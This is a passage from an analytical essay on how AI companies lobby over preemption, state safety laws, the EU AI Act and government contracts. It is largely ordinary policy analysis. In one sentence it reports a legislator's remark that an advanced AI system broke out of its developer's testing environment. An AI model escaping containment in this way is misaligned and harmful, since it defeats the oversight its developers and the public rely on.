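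The sponsors still promoted the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state laws in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). But the early praise came from people who mainly wanted safety rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* quotes supporters from nine organizations, mostly think tanks and advocacy groups, but none from a frontier developer or CCIA. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the June draft but changed sides because the new preemption clause was narrower, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*.

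One of the nine, an AI auditing institute called AVERI, wanted the bill to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, and agencies often miss deadlines. If the override took effect first, developers could face weaker rules in the meantime than they do now.

The House didn't vote on the bill before the midterm elections. Saxena found that the AI bills committees had approved over the summer, including one with audit and incident-reporting rules, had also stalled. The only AI measure Congress might plausibly have passed before November was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

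On November 19, about two weeks after the Democrats won, Trahan released a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that switched it to floor preemption, so more protective state laws would survive. She hadn't published the full text by November 29.

Also on November 19, two Democrats and a Utah Republican outlined a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling". Celeste Maloy, the Republican, said it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

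A federal floor would be of little use to a company that wants relief from state laws. At most, the company could hope that states would lose interest in writing new laws once a decent federal law existed. Developers and states could also disagree about which rules are stricter. If the federal law required a detailed incident report within a week and a state required a one-page report within a day, a developer could argue that the state's rule was less protective, and a court would have to decide.

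| Proposal | State laws it would override | What developers would owe | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's request, March 2025 | Frontier security rules, for companies taking part | Voluntary access to models | Congress didn't enact it |
| Moratorium, mid-2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | Nothing | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on model development, for three years | Safety plans, audits, incident reports | Sponsors rewrote the Commerce parts |
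| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Similar duties, plus emergency orders | No House vote before the midterms |
| FRONTIER Act revision, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Not final | Full text unpublished on November 29 |

### The cost of fifty rulebooks

The industry has a reasonable case for preemption, but the bill counts it often cites add little to it. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 were enacted. The rest cost companies only what they spent lobbying against them. Many state laws also have little to do with building models. Some target deepfakes or algorithmic discrimination, for instance, which a developer's safety team can mostly leave to the companies that use its models.

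The better argument for overriding state laws applies when a state regulates the model itself. A developer trains one model for the whole country and can't easily train a separate one for Illinois, so the strictest state sets the rule for everyone, including people in Texas who never voted for it. If two states' rules contradicted each other, the developer might be unable to comply with both. Even if the rules were compatible, a small company would need lawyers to confirm that. Kratsios similarly said in 2025 that a national standard would help smaller companies in particular.

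OpenAI adds that state laws disadvantage American companies because the laws are harder to enforce against Chinese ones. That could be true of rules that are expensive to follow, but it is much less convincing for a rule that requires a company spending billions of dollars on AI to publish a safety plan and report serious accidents.

State frontier safety laws also hadn't produced the worst kind of conflict. Trahan's summary describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as closely related, and a developer can probably satisfy all three by following the strictest on each point. Fred Humphries of Microsoft warned in 2025 of "50 conflicting approaches", a plausible outcome that hadn't occurred.

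CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue. Wagener assumes that businesses would adopt AI faster without the state laws, that faster adoption would make them more productive, and that the government would tax the gains.

Each step is plausible, but the size of each is CCIA's own assumption. The total would fall to around $40 billion if state laws did not slow adoption at all, and to roughly $320 billion if they slowed it half as much as Wagener assumes. The estimate also counts only money for the federal government, so it leaves out the money families lose to AI scams that state laws would have prevented. A company worried about compliance costs could publish what it spends on compliance, which would be better evidence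 than a forecast of national tax receipts.

The states' main reply is that nobody else is regulating AI. Public Citizen says the June draft would leave oversight to a federal government that "has repeatedly failed to pass meaningful AI protections". The moratorium is the best example, because it would have removed state laws and put nothing in their place. States can also try different approaches and copy what works. Senator Rick Scott of Florida opposed the moratorium partly for that reason, saying Congress has to let states innovate.

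This reply gets weaker as the proposed federal law gets better. The FRONTIER Act would let the federal government halt dangerous models nationwide, which no state could do. A state that still insisted on its own incident form in addition to the federal one would be protecting its own authority more than its residents. But even a good federal law can go out of date or lose its funding, and a federal ceiling on state rules would stop states from filling the gap. The three-year limit in the June draft was a sensible answer, because the override would have expired unless Congress renewed it.

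### Was anything traded?

On the linkage test, OpenAI explicitly proposed a trade. The government wanted information about advanced models and the chance to test them, and OpenAI linked these in writing to its request for preemption.

But there's no sign that anyone accepted OpenAI's offer. The moratorium offered companies relief without requiring access in return. The White House science office, which had received OpenAI's proposal, told Bloomberg it had "not been involved" in conversations about the bill, although its director, Kratsios, had spoken in favor of a national standard. The executive order didn't depend on access either. Trump and his advisers wanted to override state laws whether or not OpenAI gave them anything in return.

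The moratorium would also have helped developers the government could easily replace as much as those it needed most. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz cared about it more than almost anyone, and neither had to be indispensable to a federal agency to get it into the bill.

The timing fits the leverage explanation even less well. Frontier models became far more useful to the government between March 2025 and November 2026. By April 2026, agencies were seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos while the Pentagon was trying to get rid of the company. But each version in the House after the moratorium overrode less state law, and developers' duties grew. If the government's dependence produced favors, the industry's terms on preemption should have improved.

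This is partly because more powerful models also frighten people. When Representative Erin Houchin backed the FRONTIER Act in July, she pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. A model that can do that is valuable to intelligence agencies, but it alarms the legislators who vote on preemption.

Officials may still have wanted to override state laws partly because they thought the country's future depended on a few companies. That would be a softer kind of influence, the structural power Lindblom described. Lutnick said the ban was essential for staying ahead of America's adversaries. But he could have believed that about the industry as a whole, and that belief doesn't give OpenAI or any other single company a way to demand favors for itself.

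The companies also differed in what they wanted. OpenAI asked for relief only from frontier security rules, and only for participants. Google's request also concerned frontier development. Meta and the trade associations supported the moratorium, which went far beyond either request. CCIA was still fighting Connecticut's law months after the White House had promised to deal with the problem nationally, so CCIA evidently wasn't counting on that promise.

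### Why a friendly White House wasn't enough

Preemption has to go through Congress, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. The moratorium's supporters put it in the tax bill because that needed only a simple majority, but a handful of Republicans could still block it. In an ordinary bill, they would need votes from Democrats, who want real duties for developers in return. Those duties would offset some of what the industry hoped to gain, and weakening the preemption to win over Democrats and consumer groups would reduce that gain further.

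Preemption would take power from governors and state attorneys general, who are well organized. Many of them are Republicans, so Trump's support couldn't turn it into a purely partisan issue.

The states also have a good outside option. If Congress does nothing, their laws stay on the books and they can pass more. The industry needs a deal a little more each time another governor signs a bill. In the terms of the worked example, the companies' loss from failed talks keeps growing while the states lose almost nothing. Trump could have changed that only by making states worse off for keeping their laws, and the lawsuits and the broadband money don't seem to have done that outside Colorado.

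The industry's campaign will get harder in January, when Democrats are set to take control of both chambers of Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms, although a federal standard has become more likely. Any bill this Congress doesn't pass will have to start again, and Trump can still veto what the next Congress passes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes the threat of a veto will push Democrats toward a light-touch law.

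That could happen, but a veto would only protect companies from new federal duties. It would not remove the laws that California, New York and Illinois have already passed. To override those, the industry would have to persuade a Democratic Congress to go back to a federal ceiling on state rules, and a president who agrees with the industry can't do that for it.

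## Safety rules: asking for weaker ones and asking for stricter ones

The state safety laws that the industry wanted Congress to override were already milder than some earlier bills, partly because AI companies had lobbied on them. European law has a similar history. In these fights, a developer can threaten to pull its products out of a market or to move its headquarters and jobs somewhere friendlier. Threatening to pull products works only if people need the company's models, while any large employer can threaten to move jobs.

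Companies also ask for stricter rules, and David Sacks, the Trump adviser, calls that capture too.

### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts heavy duties on "high risk" systems, such as transparency, traceability and human oversight. In 2022 legislators were considering classifying general-purpose systems as high risk, including GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used documents released under freedom of information rules to show how OpenAI tried to prevent this. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent them a seven-page white paper.

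The paper argued that GPT-3 isn't high risk in itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. OpenAI wanted legislators to scrap an amendment covering AI-generated text and images that could pass for human work. It asked for exemptions for minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions. It also wanted to be able to update a model for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment.

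The version the European Parliament approved on June 14, 2023 gave OpenAI much of this. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. The approved text dropped the amendment and the wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently risky. It also added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions. Instead of the high-risk duties, Parliament set lighter ones for "foundation models", meaning powerful systems trained on large amounts of data. Their developers would have to prevent illegal output, disclose copyrighted training material and assess risks.

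OpenAI made these requests before it released ChatGPT, when hardly any European official depended on its models. Microsoft and Google were also arguing that the heaviest duties should fall on whoever applies AI to a risky task rather than whoever builds the general system. So OpenAI may have added little to a campaign that two much larger companies were already running.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the threat later, on May 24, 2023, when he told reporters in London, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating." The rest of the conversation was milder than the headlines. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that Altman said OpenAI would try to comply, that the law was "not inherently flawed", and that there were technical limits to what was possible.

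Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, answered that Europe's rules were not negotiable. Two days after his original remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

By Altman's own account, the softening was under way before he made the threat. DW reports that he said that same week, "we have heard it's going to get pulled back". Parliament's vote less than three weeks later is therefore weak evidence that the threat worked. The remark is still one of the plainest threats by a frontier developer to withdraw a product from a government's territory, and he took it back within two days. If it had left, OpenAI would have given up one of the world's richest markets, and Europeans could have used Google's chatbot instead.

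### Mistral and the hope of a European champion

The lighter duties for foundation models were still too heavy for some European companies. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, thinks two startups influenced the final law more than the American giants did. One was Mistral, a French company founded in April 2023 that had 22 employees. The other was Aleph Alpha, a German developer with money from SAP and Bosch, according to Fortune (2023).

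Mistral and Aleph Alpha both had remarkable access to government. Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs who had said in office that "we need more regulation". Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz. In its lobbying papers, the company insisted that the law should regulate applications of AI and not the models, and the German government took up this argument. The founder of Dust, another French startup, marveled after a dinner with President Macron that he could say something one week and hear the state announce it the next.

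In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on foundation models with "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct. According to Agence Europe, developers would publish data sheets on their models, listing bias study results and intended uses, and would get some leeway on sanctions. Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended a meeting early in protest. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he would have given the Act at most a 10 percent chance that day. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the Commission then offered a compromise that kept stricter duties for more powerful models but weakened the rules overall.

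Negotiators reached the final deal in December, after 36 hours of talks. They deleted most of the binding obligations that Parliament had proposed, including checks on fundamental rights, and kept a set of transparency rules. They reserved the heavier duties for models trained with computing power above a certain threshold. Corporate Europe Observatory said in March 2024 that only OpenAI's GPT-4 met it. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the result "perfectly manageable".

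The three governments didn't get everything they wanted, because some binding duties on models remained. But Mistral did very well, because the heaviest duties fell on a much larger American competitor.

France and Germany helped Mistral because they wanted a European alternative to American AI. Mistral was a few months old and no ministry depended on it, so it didn't win their help by being hard to replace. IAPP reports that the two governments argued for softer rules by saying that the proposed ones would hurt homegrown companies. A government may do favors for a weak company because it doesn't want to depend on a strong one, so OpenAI's leverage over Europe may have led to a regulatory favor for its rival.

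The sovereignty argument looked weaker in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that many people involved in the Act had noticed the big American companies lobbying less toward the end, as Mistral did the "dirty work" for them. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front. That remains a suspicion. A shared interest in lighter rules would also explain the behavior, since Mistral disliked the duties and would probably have opposed them without Microsoft's money.

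### Warnings about California's SB 1047

The next fight was in California, where many of the companies have their headquarters. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have required their developers to write safety and security protocols for preventing catastrophes, defined as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. In its July 2024 form, it would have created a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, and let the state sue over an inadequate protocol before anyone had been hurt.

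OpenAI and Anthropic responded very differently. In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) promised to support the bill if legislators made all the amendments it proposed, and said it might or might not support the bill if they made only some.

Its main idea was to replace inspection with deterrence. Developers would have to publish a protocol and be honest about following it, but the state wouldn't dictate the contents. If a poor protocol then contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best practices. Its own leaders had spent months on a safety policy, and applying it to a single product launch had uncovered many ambiguities.

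Wiener amended the bill on August 15. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at an advocacy group that supported the bill, lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. In its next letter, Anthropic said which of its requests had not been adopted.

| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the amended bill did |
|---|---|
| Almost no enforcement before harm occurs | Limited civil penalties to actual harm or imminent threats, but still allowed court orders |
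| No Frontier Model Division | Abolished it and moved its main tasks to an existing agency |
| Quality of a company's protocol to count in judging "reasonable care" | Added |
| No rules on uniform pricing of computing and models | Removed them |
| No penalty of perjury | Removed it |
| No customer checks by cloud providers | Kept them |
| 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours | Kept the shorter deadline |

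The first change mattered most. Brookings attributes it to Anthropic's request and thinks it significantly weakened the bill's protection, because the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices alone. Anthropic would reply that a state agency that had never built frontier models might have enforced the wrong practices. Both can be true, because limiting a rule to prevent misuse often makes it harder to enforce properly.

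In 2024 Anthropic also wanted the definition of critical harm to exclude military and intelligence operations in line with American national security objectives, so that a developer wouldn't be liable for authorized government use of force. It said Washington was the better place to debate military AI. Less than two years later it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons. The positions are compatible, since the first concerns liability for a government's actions and the second concerns whether to supply that government. But in 2024 Anthropic was evidently willing to protect its own legal position, like any other supplier.

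After getting about half of what it wanted, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21 that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it wasn't certain. Of all the attempts to soften safety rules, this comes closest to an open trade by a developer, though Anthropic was trading its political support rather than access to its models.

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill outright. It argued mainly that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the risks concern national security. It also warned that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California, and quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, on the "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in the state. OpenAI never said that it would leave. Passing on other people's warnings let it raise the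 prospect without having to act on it.

Wiener replied that OpenAI hadn't criticized "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. If companies had left California, the state could have lost jobs and tax revenue, but moving wouldn't have helped the companies much. The bill covered any company doing business in California, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* explains, so a developer that moved to Texas would have had the same duties unless it stopped serving Californians.

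Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models by size, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He rejected OpenAI's main argument and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress didn't act.

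Newsom's veto message doesn't mention relocation, but it notes that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He obviously cared about keeping them, and a governor has little reason to admit in writing that a threat worked. But Lofgren, Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, so there was plenty of ordinary political pressure. His stated reasons favored a broader law, yet the veto left the state without one for another year. That was the result OpenAI wanted, while Anthropic had bargained for a weaker bill.

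### The agreement that kept OpenAI in California

The clearest link between a company's location and a government's decision came a year later, in a dispute about OpenAI's corporate structure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to put a new for-profit company at the center of the business, a change on which $19 billion of investment depended. A coalition of foundations, nonprofits and labor unions asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to make sure the plan complied with charity law.

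The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed them. A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to leave, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI had also spent months telling officials how important it was to California's economy. Altman then called Bonta and reportedly promised that OpenAI would neither leave nor sue, even if Bonta blocked the plan. Bonta had been ready to sue but held back, according to the Journal's later account, summarized in Stocktwits' *OpenAI's Pledge To Stay In California Helped Clear Path*.

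OpenAI and the California Attorney General signed a memorandum on October 27, 2025. The Attorney General agreed not to object to the restructuring, relying on a list of commitments by OpenAI (California Attorney General, 2025). The first is that both the nonprofit and the new company will have their headquarters in California.

On the linkage test this is a real trade, with both halves in one document. The attorney general's decision was a regulatory favor, but the state got more than a promise about office space. OpenAI had originally planned to end the nonprofit's control, and gave that up in May. Under the memorandum:

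- A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair can't sit on the for-profit company's board.
- On safety and security questions, that board must ignore the financial interests of shareholders.
- Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the nonprofit pays for outside experts who help the office review major changes.

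The promise to stay is weaker than these terms because it is subject to the boards' legal duties under Delaware law, and the nonprofit only has to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to move either headquarters.

Bonta was in a strong position because he could sue. His authority extends to out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, so OpenAI might not have escaped it by leaving. If the talks had failed, OpenAI stood to lose billions in funding. California would have risked losing a large employer, but only if OpenAI was willing to move during a legal fight while its investors waited. OpenAI made most of the concessions, as the worked example of bargaining predicts.

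None of this depended on OpenAI's models. A carmaker with thousands of employees could have bargained in the same way, and many have.

### The safety laws that passed

After the veto, states turned to narrower laws. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), an article in the trade publication The Paypers. Anthropic had unsuccessfully asked for the same 15-day deadline in 2024. The company publicly endorsed SB 53 while most of the industry held back, and OpenAI eventually endorsed it too.

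New York's RAISE Act is a more direct example of a bill being weakened just before it became law. After the legislature passed a stronger version, Governor Kathy Hochul pressed lawmakers to loosen the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties, which brought the act closer to California's law, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Leading the Future, a political group whose donors include Andreessen Horowitz and an OpenAI co-founder, supported the act after those changes but also spent money to defeat its sponsor, Alex Bores.

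RAISE still differs from SB 53. The Paypers reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must report critical incidents within 72 hours from January 2027, and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. New York kept the deadline that Anthropic had called too short. If the companies had controlled the terms, they would presumably have asked for California's deadline.

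By 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was calling the company's approach to the states "reverse federalism", which means getting enough states to pass similar laws that they work like a national standard. In Illinois, OpenAI endorsed a bill that would require frontier developers to be audited, while Anthropic supported a competing bill, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With 'Reverse Federalism' Strategy*. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

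This was quite a change for OpenAI, which had told Wiener in 2024 that frontier safety was a federal matter and had opposed SB 1047, which also required audits. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's alternatives had become worse. When Newsom was deciding on SB 1047, OpenAI could hope for no law at all. Once California and New York had acted and Congress hadn't, the choice in Illinois was between a familiar law and an unfamiliar one.

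AI companies had a lot of influence over how these laws turned out, but Gizmodo's conclusion that they are now "dictating their own rules" is too strong. Two leading developers backed different bills in the same state, and at most one of them could get its way. The companies gained their influence by taking part in the legislative process and by drafting and endorsing bills. None appears to have threatened to withhold a model from New York or Illinois. Reverse federalism also undermines the industry's argument that federal preemption is needed to avoid fifty conflicting rulebooks. If a company can persuade several large states to pass similar laws, that danger is smaller than the company says.

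### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

European governments amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It also tightened the rules by banning apps that generate fake nude images.

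The most visible pressure came from manufacturers. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz backed a push to ease restrictions on industrial AI, since other laws already cover many of the products. Siemens wanted to end "double regulation". Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead negotiator, warned that moving everything to industry-specific laws would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics", according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. Social Democrats in the German parliament also opposed Merz. A day before what was supposed to be the final negotiation, they wrote to their European colleagues that the changes would help foreign companies more than European ones, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter.

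A German chancellor has strong reasons to listen to Siemens, but they have nothing to do with frontier models. Around the same time, Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing about Mythos because members were worried about the risks. If dependence on frontier developers were driving European policy, one would expect the delays to cover those developers' duties. Instead, the postponed duties cover AI in high-risk uses, and they burden factories, hospitals and employers as well as software companies.

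### Is asking for stricter rules also capture?

In October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published an essay arguing that people were pretending AI couldn't threaten humanity. Sacks responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to eWeek's *Anthropic Feud With the White House Exposes Deep Divide on AI Oversight* (2025), the company's support for SB 53 had helped provoke him.

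The theory behind the charge is respectable. Dickinson cites the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit. Anthropic could be exaggerating the danger of AI to get rules that only it and a few others can afford to follow.

Clark called the criticism "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many issues. He said the company would have preferred a federal rule and had turned to California because the federal government hadn't acted, and he asked whether Sacks had published a plan for federal regulation. That is a fair question, but it doesn't answer the charge, because a company can seek regulatory capture whether or not its critic has a plan.

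SB 1047 exempted anyone who spent less than $100 million training a model. Anthropic asked for a way to raise the threshold later, so that the law would cover fewer companies, and for a high bar for imposing duties on companies that modified someone else's model. RAISE applies to companies starting at $500 million in revenue. A startup with twenty employees has no duties under rules like these, so the cost of complying can't be what keeps it out of the market.

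The charge is more plausible when the rules affect mid-sized companies. Suppose that audits and reports cost $5 million a year. A developer with $500 million in revenue would pay 1 percent of it, and one with $50 billion would pay 0.01 percent. A challenger would start paying just as it became large enough to compete. This would give the biggest developers a real advantage, but 1 percent of revenue seems unlikely to stop a company that already spends hundreds of millions on training. A rule that required an expensive license for each model could stop it.

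Thresholds that exempt small models and companies make a safety law less useful to incumbents, but they can also make it less protective. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it left out small models that might be dangerous. A law that covered those models would apply to more small companies, which would bring it closer to what Sacks describes.

Anthropic benefits from rules that match what it already does. It had a safety policy before SB 1047 existed, and it told Newsom that some competitors had no such policy or were vague about theirs. Requiring everyone to write one would add almost nothing to Anthropic's burden. But OpenAI and Google had similar policies, so the burden would fall mainly on other large developers that had avoided writing one. Anthropic also volunteered to take on costly liability for catastrophes caused partly by other people's misuse of its models.

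Anthropic spent the summer of 2024 weakening SB 1047, which is the main evidence against Sacks's claim that it wanted regulation as a barrier to competitors. A company with that aim is unlikely to have asked California to abolish the regulator. Critics of the amendments could also call them capture, of the more familiar kind in which a company weakens the rules it faces. Under the strict definition that Wei and colleagues used in their 2024 interviews, either accusation needs evidence that the resulting rule was bad for the public, not just that a company liked it.

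### Safety arguments for weaker oversight

Companies can also use talk of safety to get less oversight. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarizes work by the researchers Yew and Judge, who argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer governments toward voluntary standards that favor AI firms. OpenAI's 2022 white paper fits this pattern well. It described the company's safeguards at length, called its approach "industry-leading", and appeared to suggest that this was enough to keep its systems out of the high-risk class. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused to let them become a legal minimum.

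In the debate over SB 1047, Anthropic also argued that safety science was young and that companies knew more than the state, which any company would say about its regulator. But it wanted the law to require developers to publish their safety protocols and tell the truth about them, so it accepted the legal minimum that OpenAI had resisted in Europe.

Tran and colleagues tested a related worry, that businesses swamp regulators with technical information. They collected 13,698 public comments on 40 AI proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. After they removed duplicates, short submissions and other unsuitable files, 2,664 remained. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its performance against documents they had labeled by hand.

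In comments of the same length, universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law than businesses did. So the researchers found little sign that public comments alone allow companies to capture an agency through the volume of information they submit.

This is reassuring about public comments, but private contact with officials is more worrying. Aleph Alpha met with ministers, Altman phoned Bonta, and OpenAI sent its white paper to officials who didn't publish it, none of which would appear in a federal docket. A company with that kind of access may not need to cite much research in a public comment. The study also measures only what companies submit, not what agencies do with it. It cites an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

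The researchers also repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match a group's preferences without the group having captured anyone. This applies to several episodes here. For example, Parliament's 2023 text matched requests from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and perhaps also the views of legislators who had never read the white paper.

### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

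The rules Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) go much further than SB 53. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators inside their labs. The government could block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Sacks again called the proposal "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

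Sacks has a better case this time. A government that can block training could let the leading companies finish training their models and then stop a challenger, whereas publishing a safety plan can't keep a competitor from training one. An official who relied on the leading companies for technical advice might favor them in this way with good intentions. Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had all backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. Competitors may agree to slow down together because they are frightened or because competition is expensive.

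The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. If every American developer has to wait, their ranking may not change much, but a developer the rule doesn't cover gains two or three months on all of them. The company with the strongest model has the most to lose from that. A leading developer that cared only about its position would probably prefer a rule requiring a license it already held.

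Officials with the power to block training could also punish Anthropic again by holding up its next model and citing safety, which would be harder to challenge in court than a four-page memo about sabotage. A company trying to increase its leverage over the government would be unwise to ask for officials to have this power. Amodei may think the danger from AI justifies the risk of abuse, or may expect Congress to write in enough protection against it. Either way, the proposal would make Anthropic more dependent on the government's goodwill than it was when it refused the Pentagon.

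## Government contracts as a favor and as a source of leverage

A government contract brings a company money and reassures other customers that a demanding buyer has checked the product. Companies compete for contracts for both reasons, so winning one counts as a regulatory favor, and competitors don't automatically share it. But a contract also makes the government more dependent on the company, which gives the company leverage at renewal. A company might therefore accept almost nothing for the first contract and expect better terms on the second.

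### The Pentagon's 2025 awards

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's digital and AI office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025), though the companies may have received much less. The companies were to build prototypes of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, for intelligence, business and combat.

The prototypes mattered more than the money because, Biddle reports, they became the basis for the AI tools the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks. Companies in the pilot therefore had a head start on the larger contracts that followed.

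The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models, so that the military could "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Biddle that this reasoning was dubious and dangerous. The arrangement at least makes the Pentagon rely on its suppliers to advise it on whether to trust their next products.

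But the Pentagon also made each company easier to replace by hiring four of them for similar work. On May 1, 2026, it announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified systems. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a letter to Hegseth that July that the department had disclosed "virtually no details" of the terms (Warren, 2026). Outsiders can't check whether those agreements contain use restrictions, or whether the companies got anything besides the work.

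### ChatGPT for a dollar

Civilian agencies got their models almost free. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA) announced that any federal agency could buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1, including training and 60 days of unlimited use of the most advanced models (GSA, 2025). The previous contract price was $191 per user per year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. An agency with 10,000 employees would have paid $1.91 million a year at that price.

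Within a week, Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025). Google then undercut both companies by charging 47 cents per agency for Gemini (GSA, 2025). Agencies that bought xAI's cheap version of Grok could upgrade to subscriptions that meet government security standards, which gave agencies with sensitive data a reason to upgrade (GSA, 2025).

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the government has already lost its leverage because of these prices. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending, but behavioral dependency might lock in federal workers* (2026) describes her argument. Federal purchasing rules warn agencies about suppliers that bid below cost to win a contract, because the supplier can raise the price once the agency depends on it. Tillipman thinks dependence on the AI tools comes from habit, as people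 build up projects and routines in one tool, and she admitted that she would "weep" if she had to delete her own Claude account. She doesn't think the deals lock agencies in technically, since another chatbot can do most of the same tasks.

Laura Stanton, the GSA official in charge of federal purchasing, thinks buying for the whole government at once increases its leverage. When dozens of agencies negotiate separately, they pay different prices for the same software and none of them is a very important customer. Her view is largely compatible with Tillipman's, since buying together strengthens the government's bargaining position before it signs a contract, even if dependence weakens that position later. Tillipman wanted agencies to secure their later terms while prices were low, because their leverage "will not survive renewal."

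### What happened at renewal

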